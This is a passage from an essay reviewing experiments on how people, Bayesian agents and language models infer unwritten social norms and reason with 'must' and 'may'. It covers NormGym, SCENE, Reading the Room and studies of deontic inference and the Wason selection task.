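| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The usual explanation is that people expect a teacher to be knowledgeable and helpful. If mice could go anywhere, a teacher would have no reason to say that they may visit the red barn. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned this way about the green barn, assuming that if it were off limits there would be a rule against visiting it.

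The obligation rules produced a less clear result. The average rating for "permitted" was slightly above the midpoint of 3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did reliably deny that the green barn was forbidden. Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six with a simpler version. Of the 33 who heard that mice "have to" go into two barns, 23 said it was not okay to go into the green one. The children may have been cautious about doing anything beyond what the rules required, or they may have confused what mice have to do with what they can do. Neither adults nor children generally inferred a new obligation from any of the rules.

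When people learn both permissions and prohibitions, they seem to lean towards assuming that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. In one of Gaus and Nichols's experiments, 93 people learned permissions, prohibitions or both. The answers of those who learned both differed strongly from the permission group's (t = 6.98) but only slightly from the prohibition group's (t = 2.05).

These experiments show that people can infer a default from a handful of rules, but the task was easy because the farm's rulebook was complete and written to teach mice. A real rulebook seldom lists all of a community's norms. Gaus and Nichols describe a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed a six off the last ball to tie with Australia. Greg Chappell, the Australian captain, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made a six impossible. Officials deemed this within the rules, but the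 uproar eventually involved the Australian prime minister. Someone who had learned natural liberty from the rules of cricket would have misjudged what cricketers thought they were allowed to do, despite understanding the rules correctly.

### An algorithm that infers norms from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested whether a program could infer norms from conduct without testimony or sanctions. In their simulation, agents gather apples beside a river. The apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and cleaning it takes effort. Each agent has a territory and a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer.

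Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, nobody was to pick apples where too few remained, cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and farmers had to pay cleaners in apples. A new agent watched them for 300 time steps and tried to learn the norms in roughly the following way:

1. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms. A prohibition specifies a type of action and a forbidden result. An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% polluted, clean it within 20 steps".
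2. It gives each norm a low initial probability.
3. For each norm, it works out how valuable each action would be to an agent who wanted apples and obeyed that norm. If the value of an action is Q, the probability of the action is proportional to e^Q, so agents usually choose the better actions but sometimes make mistakes.
4. When another agent acts, it compares how likely that action was with and without the norm, and updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule.
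5. It treats a norm as real, and obeys it, once the norm's probability is high enough. The researchers counted a norm as learned at 95%.

Suppose a learner sees an agent walk past an apple in someone else's territory. In this invented example, taking the apple is worth 2 without a norm and leaving it is worth 0, so the probability of leaving it is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If there is a norm against taking it, violating the norm lowers the value of taking the apple to −2, and the probability of leaving it rises to about 88%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the norm is therefore about 7.4. If the learner initially assigns the norm a probability of 5%, that probability rises to 28% after one such observation, 74% after two and about 95.5% after three.

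This method avoids the two-door problem because the learner already has the information that agents like apples, so when an agent leaves an apple behind, a norm is the main explanation available. The visitors to the hall might have preferred door A, and that preference would explain their conduct without a norm.

By the end, the learner had found 83% of the five norms on average over 13 runs. Earlier systems that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the learner accepted were among the five, which implies that it accepted roughly 13 norms, about nine of them wrongly. Between a quarter of the way through and the end, the share of real norms it had found rose from 25% to 83%, but the share of accepted norms that were correct fell from 47% to 32%. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the norms the learner had accepted by the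 end were correct.

The score overstates how serious some of these mistakes are. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted, they must also clean it when it is more than 40% polluted, but only one of these rules was on the official list. The program judged each rule separately, so finding one did not lower its confidence in another that explained the same behaviour.

Other mistakes are what the sceptic would expect. The learner sometimes concluded that agents were not allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted. There was no such rule, but the river was rarely that polluted because the cleaners kept it cleaner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition".

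The learner also missed the farmers' real duty to pay their cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to pay them and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the duty, so its confidence in it averaged only 0.4.

In another experiment, three learners started with no experienced agents to copy. They tried out possible norms, watched one another do the same, and ended up sharing strong beliefs in several norms, many of which served no purpose. Because they assumed that a community has norms, they inferred some that nobody had put there. Whether they were mistaken depends on one's theory of institutions. An equilibrium theorist could say that their beliefs became true once they all followed the norms and expected one another to do so.

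### What the learner has to start with

The sceptic is still right that a learner can infer norms only if it can represent them as hypotheses. If its only hypotheses about the hall are of the form "*n*% of visitors use A", it will never infer "B is forbidden", however many visitors and rebukes it observes. It will only get better at predicting what visitors do and when they are rebuked.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan partly supplied the norms in their simulation, because they wrote the templates for all 68 possibilities. But they did not tell the learner which five were in force. There are more than 10 million ways to choose five norms from 68, so the learner had to get most of that information from the agents' behaviour.

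All learning from data depends on hypotheses in a similar way. A scientist who could not represent the idea of an unseen planet would never infer one from the orbits of the others, but being able to consider the idea would not by itself give her the conclusion. It therefore seems wrong to count a space of possible norms as explicit supply, which means giving a system the rules themselves or a record of who has which status. A contrived rule can always fit every past case and differ on the next, but rules that people state explicitly have the same problem.

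Nobody gives a language model a list of possible norms either. Its network only has to be able to encode the difference between a forbidden act and an unpopular one, and its training has to reward it for doing so. Training on text full of "must", "may" and "sorry" probably does. The model might then learn from particular rules what to expect of rules in general, as Ayars and Nichols think people do.

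But a learner can find only the kinds of norm it can represent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function that labels any history of behaviour 0 if it complies and 1 if it violates the norm. Their learner could represent a permission only as the lack of a prohibition, so it could not have distinguished a treasurer's explicit £500 allowance from a matter that the rules never mention. Nor could it have represented a signature that breaks no rule but has no effect. More observations would not have helped, because none of its hypotheses could express either distinction.

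Some facts about norms do not appear in the data. If nobody has ever signed a £600 claim, discussed one or written a rule about one, the data cannot show whether signing one would be forbidden or void. Someone has to say which it is, or accept that there may be no answer.

### Hume's point about "is" and "ought"

People sometimes express the sceptic's argument by saying that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The phrase comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. On the usual reading, he meant that factual premises alone do not justify a conclusion about what anyone ought to do without a further premise about what matters or what people ought to do.

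The sceptic's argument is about what a learner can find out, whereas Hume was concerned with justification. "The hall forbids visitors to use door B" is a normative proposition, so it is true or false. A learner who infers it from signs and rebukes is inferring one fact from others. That inference is uncertain, but it does not move from "is" to "ought", which is the step Hume questioned.

Learning a community's norms does not settle whether the learner should follow them. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's main experiment, the new agent inferred the probable norms by watching the others, but it obeyed them because its designers had decided in advance to give it a large penalty for violating any norm it believed was in force. Anyone who builds such an agent for a real community also has to decide whether it will comply, and should not base that decision on the agent having identified the norms correctly.

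## Whether language models pick up unwritten rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learner a list of 68 possible norms, which a language model joining an unfamiliar group would not have. It is hard to test whether a language model can work out a new norm, because it has read about thousands of norms in training. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models short stories about littering, queueing and other familiar norms. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL answered more than 96% of the questions correctly, but they could have done so using what they already knew about those norms.

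The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the boycott model and the theory of silly rules, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that AI systems need a more general ability, *normative competence*, which is the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts. She claims that anyone could do this in any human community at any point in history. She and her colleagues have since run two experiments on whether language models can do it, using rules so arbitrary that they are very unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

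### A café with a hidden rule

In *NormGym*, the model plays a customer in a simulated café with five to nine others. At each step it can move one square or wait. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. A hidden rule forbids some moves, but the model can still make them. When it makes a forbidden move, a red cross appears beside it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. Other customers who break the rule get red crosses too.

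The researchers wrote 50 rules in four families:

- Twelve *access* rules restrict where customers may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Eleven *procedure* rules restrict how or when they may act. For example, nobody may move on two consecutive turns.
- Sixteen *coordination* rules set the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag.
- Eleven *allocation* rules share out doors, seats and space. For example, customers in orange shirts leave by one door and those in green by another.

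Many rules within a family are close variants, so a model must identify which rule about doors the café has, not just that it has one.

The model has 200 steps to learn the rule, and at each step it writes down its best guess. At least one customer ignores the rule, so the model can observe violations. The researchers then freeze the final guess and test the model three times in the café and three times in a different setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The model succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

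If only violations were counted, a model could score well just by waiting. Simple networks trained from scratch with the same penalties waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the café tests they did nothing but wait.

| | Success in the café | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
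| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 had little trouble getting around the café, completing 95.7% of its goals when violations were not counted. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule helped most on the queueing rules, where its success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

The human figure of 88.0% counts only the best person on each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule. If each person had an even chance of mastering a rule, at least one person in a group of four would do so about 94% of the time. The figure shows that most of the rules can be learned in 200 steps, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it doesn't show that an average person would beat Opus 5.

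### Learning from other people's mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stalled, even though the models kept breaking the rules. The guesses improved most after a model broke a rule itself, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after it saw others comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that customers must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other customers made 173 such moves and none drew a penalty. The model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself. Even if the café penalized only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been about one in 80 million.

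However, the model never saw all 173 moves at once. Its written memory covered the last ten steps and recorded its own penalties, including up to five older ones. Other customers' penalties appeared only as red crosses in the picture of the current step, so the model saw about three relevant moves at a time and would have had to keep its own tally. People used the same interface and mostly reported learning by watching others, or equally from others and their own mistakes, but people can remember what they saw a minute ago. This design may partly explain why the models seemed to respond little to other customers. Adding everyone's penalties to the written memory would be a simple way to check.

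Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules helped it only a little on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another customer's move broke the rule raised its accuracy at judging from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its success in the café stayed at zero. Training it both to judge and to act raised its success to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 café tests. Even then, it barely revised its guesses after watching others. A model can apparently learn to recognise a violation when asked about one without learning to look for violations when it needs the information. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

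In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) found some evidence that stronger models learn from other people's behaviour. They put six models into simulated group chats whose other members followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach, the less often the model breached it afterwards (rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models, all open-weight, showed no clear relationship.

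This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measure starts from the model's own first breach, which the others almost always punished. It therefore can't distinguish between learning from others' examples and learning from a reprimand. If a norm came naturally to a model, the model would also first breach it late, after many demonstrations, and rarely breach it again. Some norms came much more naturally than others. On average, the models complied 99% of the time when the group preferred informal forms of address, but only 64% when it preferred formal ones.

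SCENE also measured how often models made amends after a reprimand. Opus 4.7 did so 84% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 58%. The six models together responded less often to mockery (61%) than to direct criticism (80%), which suggests that they sometimes missed the point of a joke at their expense. But SCENE counted an apology as making amends. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that tests should measure what models do, because models may apologise and promise to change without changing anything. NormGym meets that standard, since a model that breaks the rule fails even if it apologises.

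### A debate that shuts out newcomers

In the *Reading the Room* experiment, a small model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two copies of GPT-5-nano to discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. The GPT-5-nano copies follow a hidden rule about how to write. If Gemma's message also follows the rule, they share their reasoning, which helps Gemma answer correctly; otherwise, they reply "No response." Gemma mostly watches at first and takes part more as the questions go on.

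Some of the 48 rules require a particular symbol or emoji. Others require the message to begin with the invented word "gramblix", use "drendal" instead of "and", or contain the word "true" exactly twice.

With only a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer hardly ever followed the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. But its instructions never mentioned a rule and said only that it should find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if the others were avoiding discussion. The NormGym prompt, by contrast, said that a social norm might apply and asked the model to infer it. The debate result therefore shows that models may fail to suspect a hidden rule, not that they are unable to work one out. This is still a serious weakness, because groups don't usually announce that they have unwritten rules.

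The researchers then added a *normative module*, a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to resemble past transcripts, without ever stating a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* writes down a rule and then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that followed the rule with messages that the group rejected.
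- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what each of the other agents seems to believe the rule is.

Direct Edit did best, following the rule about 61% of the time. Across the four designs, messages followed the rule about 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B rewrote them, but only about 35% of the time with either Qwen3 8B or GPT-5-nano.

Direct Edit shows that a system can often comply with a rule without ever stating it, but its failures suggest that it was sometimes not following a general rule. With Qwen3 8B, it followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A system that had represented the rule as "begin with this word" should have done about equally well with both words.

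A module can score low even when it has inferred the rule. Rules that required an exact number of repetitions had an average success rate of 17%, but a model that has inferred that it must write "true" twice can still miscount. The Contrastive module was also handicapped by its editing instructions, which called for plain text with no special characters even though a third of the rules required a symbol or an emoji.

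### Copying habits that are not rules

In another experiment, the debaters also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. For example, when the rule was to include a lightning bolt, one module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

This could be a sensible precaution, since a newcomer who doesn't know which of four marks will get it into the debate can include all four by adding a few characters. The researchers therefore made copying harder. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other debaters habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the rewriting models, both fell by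 more than half. The researchers concluded that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

That conclusion is too strong for Direct Edit. Its instructions were to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", so a model that added a sonnet was following them. The results for Contrastive and Theory of Mind are better evidence, because those modules were told to look for a rule and could compare accepted messages with rejected ones. They copied fewer habits than the other modules but still copied some.

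NormGym seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other customers an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

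The two findings conflict less than they appear to:

| | NormGym | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three smaller models as rewriters |
| Rules | Eight that the model had already mastered | Rules from the full list, including hard ones |
| Sanction | A red cross on a particular move | A refusal that could concern any part of the message |
| Who has the habit | Every other customer | Individual debaters |
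| What counts as failure | Breaking the rule or missing a goal | Copying the habit |

The last row matters most because a customer who copied everyone's pauses would take longer to cross the café but could still get full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score therefore doesn't show that it ignored the habit. The choice of rules also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because a habit is less likely to confuse a model about a rule it finds easy. But the habit was harder to dismiss in NormGym, where everyone shared it, than in the debate, where a module could have detected that one agent left out the star and still got a reply.

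The most likely explanation is that strong models can tell a habit from a rule when it is clear which act was sanctioned, and that weaker models struggle when it isn't. Nobody has tested this by running the same models on both tasks.

Strong models also invent rules. NormGym split each final guess into separate rules and found that 43% of those in Opus 5's guesses had no basis in the real norm. Another 29% restated the task instructions. In one case, Opus 5 worked out that the queue bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. The Bayesian learner in the orchard made similar mistakes.

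NormGym's score mostly doesn't reflect these imaginary bans. A customer who obeys one usually has to take a detour at worst, so a model can still succeed even if it wrongly believes that many permitted moves are forbidden. The test is therefore much better at detecting missed prohibitions than missed permissions. To test whether a model has learned what the café allows, the researchers could ask it about moves it has never seen anyone make.

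### Over-imitation in children

Developmental psychologists use the term *over-imitation* for copying actions that have no apparent function. They first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the steps that plainly did nothing, whereas chimpanzees given such tasks skip those steps.

Adults copy useless steps too. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports an experiment on people who did not know they were taking part. Of the 100 who saw a demonstration, 84 performed at least some of the useless steps, compared with 18 of the 121 who saw no demonstration. Young children, older children and adults did not differ significantly.

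Copying a useless step can be a sign that someone has inferred a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which a puppet takes a turn after the child and leaves out the useless step. Children often object that the puppet has made a mistake. They appear to have concluded that everyone should include the step, not just that this way of doing the task gets the reward.

But children copy selectively. *Rational over-imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016) found that preschoolers consider material costs when deciding whether to copy useless actions. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first, but preferred to copy the kind ones once they knew that the task had more than one solution. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, children also copy differently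 depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention.

*Reading the Room* contrasts this selectivity with the modules that went on copying burdensome habits. The contrast is suggestive, but the children and the models faced different problems. A child who can see into the box can tell that a step does nothing to release the reward. In the debate, every rule is pointless by design, so a newcomer can tell a rule from a habit only by noticing which omissions the group punishes.

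### Inferring a rule and following a stated one

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate roughly doubled when the researchers told it the rule. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the rule, so a poor score on discovery is not good evidence that a model cannot represent a norm. Similarly, a new member of a gardening club who fails to guess that the tall watering can is reserved for the secretary may understand the rule once somebody explains it.

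The told model also did nearly as well in settings it had not seen as in the café. In a new room, it could follow an arbitrary rule that it was very unlikely to have read before, even when this meant giving up the shortest route. It still failed about one time in ten. In the café, it never failed on the access rules and did worst on the procedure and allocation rules, where it succeeded 84.8% of the time.

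This partly passes the separation test, since the model distinguished moves it could make from moves it should avoid. But a model could do the same by treating a forbidden move only as one that carries a penalty, and NormGym's prompt sets a penalty of 20 points for each violation. Anagnou and Salge criticise experiments on norms among language models for telling the agents what is at stake in this way, because the results then provide little evidence of what the models would treat as important without being told.

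In NormGym, every violation is penalised with a red cross, and nothing else is. A model that had learned only which moves are penalised would therefore score the same as one that had learned which moves the café forbids. A further test could distinguish the two models by having the café overlook some violations and occasionally penalise customers who had done nothing wrong, then asking the model which customers had broken the rule.

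## How language models reason with "must" and "may"

Anyone who understands what "forbidden" means, and not just which moves are penalized, can infer what follows from it. For example, if a café's rules forbid leaving by the left door, customers may not leave that way, and the rules do not require them to. Asking models about such inferences is a simple version of the inference test. A group at Keio University in Tokyo has done most of this research.

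### Two puzzles about "or"

In standard deontic logic, an act is obligatory if it is done in every acceptable world and permitted if it is done in at least one. Whatever is obligatory is therefore permitted, as long as there is an acceptable world. Most such inferences agree with ordinary judgement, but two that involve "or" do not.

Suppose a club's rules say that members may park in the yard or the lane. A member will conclude that she may park in the yard. Philosophers call this inference *free choice*, and standard deontic logic does not support it. In that logic, the rule is true if members park in the yard or the lane in at least one acceptable world, so it can be true even if they may park only in the lane.

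If the missing inference were simply added to the logic, a single permission would make everything permitted. "You may post the letter" already implies "you may post it or burn it", because any world in which you post it is one in which you post it or burn it. With free choice added, "you may burn it" would follow.

*Ross's paradox*, named after the Danish philosopher Alf Ross, concerns obligation. If you post the letter in every acceptable world, you also post it or burn it in every one, so "you must post the letter" implies "you must post it or burn it". Most people reject this inference, probably because the conclusion suggests that burning the letter would satisfy the obligation.

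Logicians disagree about whether to revise the logic. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) argues that Ross's paradox is not a paradox, since the conclusion is true only because of the posting and never makes burning an acceptable alternative. *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) describes a revised system by Maria Aloni in which "A or B" requires both alternatives to be possible, so free choice follows. A model that does not infer that members may park in the yard might therefore be applying textbook logic correctly.

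### Eleven patterns of inference

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) asked five models released in 2024 whether a conclusion followed from a premise. Their 640 problems covered 11 patterns of inference with words such as "must" and "may". For eight of the patterns, they also wrote matching *epistemic* problems, which are about what is certain or possible.

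Without worked examples, the models got between 70% and 84% of the deontic problems right and between 76% and 94% of the epistemic ones. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the deontic set includes three extra patterns with "or", where the right answer is disputed. On the eight shared patterns, GPT-4o scored 91% on deontic problems and 94% on epistemic ones, Llama 3.3 70B scored 92% on both, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on deontic problems. Only Phi-4 had a large gap, scoring 83% on deontic problems and 92% on epistemic ones.

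The results varied far more between patterns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on nine of them:

| Inference | Correct answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required, so permitted not to | Yes | 97 | 100 | 98 | 93 | 100 |
| Permitted not to, so not required | Yes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 77 | 98 |
| Not permitted, so required not to | Yes | 72 | 77 | 85 | 67 | 93 |
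| Required, so permitted | Yes | 57 | 38 | 82 | 68 | 38 |
| Not permitted, so not required | Yes | 100 | 82 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Permitted, so required | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Not required, so not permitted | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Permitted not to, so required not to | No | 100 | 100 | 70 | 67 | 47 |
| Must do A, so must do A or B | No (disputed) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 68 | 53 |

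The other two patterns concern permission and "or". The models mostly accepted free choice. But they also tended to accept "you may eat cake, so you may eat cake or cookies", which the researchers counted as a mistake, although standard deontic logic allows it. The published table seems to have the columns for these two patterns swapped, so the exact figures are uncertain.

"Required, so permitted" and "not permitted, so not required" are *contrapositives*, meaning that swapping and negating the two parts of one gives the other. In standard logic, anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. GPT-4o accepted the second every time but the first only 57% of the time.

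Part of this apparent contradiction comes from the wording. One problem asked whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o said no, on the grounds that having a choice makes the act optional, and many people would agree. "May" can also suggest "need not". For example, someone who hears that she may take the train might assume she doesn't have to. "Not permitted" doesn't suggest this, so a speaker can reject the inference from "must" to "may" and accept the one that uses "not permitted" without being confused about norms. A fairer test would replace "you may" with "it would not break the rules to". If a model still rejected the inference, its answer would be much harder to defend.

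### Invented words

The researchers also varied the acts, so that some problems agreed with common sense, some contradicted it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used invented words ("it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet").

The invented words make the strictest test, for the same reason as the invented office of compost warden. Nobody has written about how often people flibbertigibbet or whether they should, so a model has to work out the answer from words like "must", "may" and "not". It could still rely on how often certain phrases occur together, such as "not required" and "optional", but not on how common or acceptable the act is.

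Ten of the patterns used all three kinds of content. On those, replacing common-sense content with invented words lowered GPT-4o's score only from 94% to 90.5%. Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 lost at most three points, and GPT-4o-mini gained 3.5. These four models were evidently not relying on knowledge of what people usually do for most of their answers.

Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79% to 61.5%. With invented words, it correctly accepted "not permitted, so not required" 95% of the time, but it also wrongly accepted "not required, so not permitted" 85% of the time. It seems to have treated "not required" and "not permitted" as roughly equivalent. Common-sense content had hidden this problem. With that content, the model made the second inference only 30% of the time, probably because conclusions like "you are not allowed to use the internet" are implausible.

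Even the better models may have had some help from familiar content, perhaps accepting the conclusion because it was obviously true anyway. Across all five models, accuracy on "required, so permitted" fell from 69% with common-sense content to 36% with invented words, while accuracy on its contrapositive stayed above 90%.

Showing GPT-4o one worked example of every pattern raised its overall score on the deontic problems from 84% to 97%. Some of that gain may come from copying, since a model can take the answer from the example with the same form. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step hardly changed its overall score, but its accuracy on the pattern "not permitted, so required not to" fell from 72% to 32%.

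### Models that follow the textbook

Since then, developers have released *reasoning models*, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared four of them, all from 2025, with three models without this training. They wrote 20 problems for each of ten patterns and scored the answers against everyday judgement:

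| Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Other models, step by step | Other models, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "you may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake" | 36% | 80% | 95% |
| Accept "you may take the train, so you may also not take it" | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| Reject "you must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie" | 13% | 50% | 3% |

The researchers took the "everyday" answers from the literature on logic and language and did not ask people to judge these problems. The models' high score when they answered at once may also partly reflect a tendency to say yes, since the same models failed to reject the invalid inference "it is raining, so it is raining and it is cold" 43% of the time.

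The reasoning models were mostly applying standard logic. When they were told to answer with what people would naturally infer, their share of everyday answers on the disputed patterns rose from 9–31% to 49–76%. When they were told to use strict formal logic, it fell to 6% or less. The models could therefore use either standard to some extent, but they were much better at the formal one.

This could still mislead people in practice. Suppose a rule lets members park in "the yard or the lane", and a member asks a chatbot whether she may park in the yard. The answer "that does not follow" would be wrong about the rule, because whoever wrote it meant to permit both.

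Nobody appears to have published results from these tests for the strongest models of late 2026. The four reasoning models from 2025 made no mistakes on the patterns where logic and everyday judgement agree, although none of those patterns was about obligation or permission. The newest models are unlikely to confuse "not required" with "not permitted". Their answers about free choice are harder to predict, because better training in formal logic could make those answers worse.

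### Looking for violations

The Keio group also used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards have a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the rule is "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has an uppercase letter". The visible sides show D, d, 7 and an even number. Checking the rule requires turning over 7 and d, because only an odd number with a lowercase letter would break it. Fewer than 10% of people choose these two cards, and many choose 7 and D instead.

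People do much better when the rule is a norm, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". They see that they should check the cases where blood was spilled and the cases where the nurse wore no gloves.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models 80 problems with deontic rules and 80 with descriptive ones. An answer counted only if it named exactly the right two cards. Without worked examples, all nine models did better on the deontic rules, by between 5 and 45 percentage points:

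| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

Models differ in the same direction as people, though the best models do far better than people on the abstract version. The puzzle is famous, so it may have been in their training data.

Some of the difference may come from the rules' content. The deontic rules were about people doing things, and many of the descriptive ones paired things like shapes and colours. But many of the deontic rules were strange too, such as one that required a guard to unlock a door if it was sunny. Comparing "if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room" with "if the lamp is on, the visitor enters the room" would isolate the effect of "must".

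The task also doesn't test the most important difference between the two kinds of rule. The instructions asked which cards to turn over to verify that the rule "holds true". A card with 7 on one side and d on the other would show that the rule about letters is false. A nurse without gloves would break the rule about gloves, but that rule would still be in force. Both rules call for the same choice of cards, so a model could get every answer right without distinguishing a broken rule from a false one.

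The weaker models tended to choose cards that the rule mentioned, ignoring words like "not", a mistake that psychologists have also found in people. On deontic rules, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could reveal a violation 92.5% of the time if the rule mentioned what the card showed and 47.5% of the time if it didn't. A prohibition mentions the act that breaks it, whereas people break a duty by not doing the act it mentions. This model therefore found breaches of prohibitions about twice as often as neglected duties. The larger gpt-oss-120b found both every time.

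### A keyword in place of an obligation

The best evidence that a word can serve as a proxy for obligation comes from *Deontological Keyword Bias*. The researchers took 445 sentences about everyday situations that they had classed as involving no obligation, and asked models whether each was deontic. GPT-4o classed 2% of them as deontic, and 98% after the researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure rose from 1% to 86%. The added words also affected people's judgments, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how clearly a sentence expressed an obligation, they raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

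The wording of the question explains part of this effect. A linguist might well call "you should take an umbrella" deontic, even though nobody has a duty to take one. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and one other model answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the keyword. The keyword still misled some of the other models.

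The opposite mistake is more worrying, because many duties, particularly unwritten ones, are expressed without "must", and a model that relies on the word will miss them. The researchers also used sentences that do describe obligations, such as one about a father updating his children's emergency contacts at school. When these sentences had no keyword, people rated them 3.11 on average, but GPT-4o rated them 0.30.

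Prompting removed much of the bias. In one test, six models wrongly found an obligation in 88% of everyday sentences that contained keywords. Adding two positive and two negative examples to the prompt reduced this to 41%, and examples that also explained their reasoning reduced it to 28%. The models still recognised about 95% of the real obligations, which also contained keywords.

The examples alone reduced GPT-4o's errors from 62% to 6%, and adding reasoning did not reduce them further (8%). Four examples are hardly enough to teach a model what an obligation is, so GPT-4o could probably already make the distinction but relied on the keyword until the examples showed that this was not enough. Qwen2 7B still made the mistake 47% of the time with both the examples and the reasoning.

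The keywords also mattered less when the model reasoned about a particular duty. The researchers gave it 110 scenarios in which someone could not do what they were obliged to do, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding a keyword to the description of the duty made little difference to the answers.

### How often models use the words

In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted how often models themselves use "must", "should", "have to" and similar expressions when replying to people who wanted personal advice or a judgement on their behaviour. Human replies contained 47.9 of these expressions per 10,000 words in one setting and 51.0 in the other. All eleven models used fewer, between 13.0 and 33.5. The gap also appeared in fiction, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 9.7 per 10,000 words and people responding to the same prompts used 25.7.

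When writing journalism and answering questions, models used "must" and "need to" slightly more than people did, and "have to" and "should" less. Hart and colleagues think models have picked up the style of formal prose, though they accept that later training in how to respond may also play a part.

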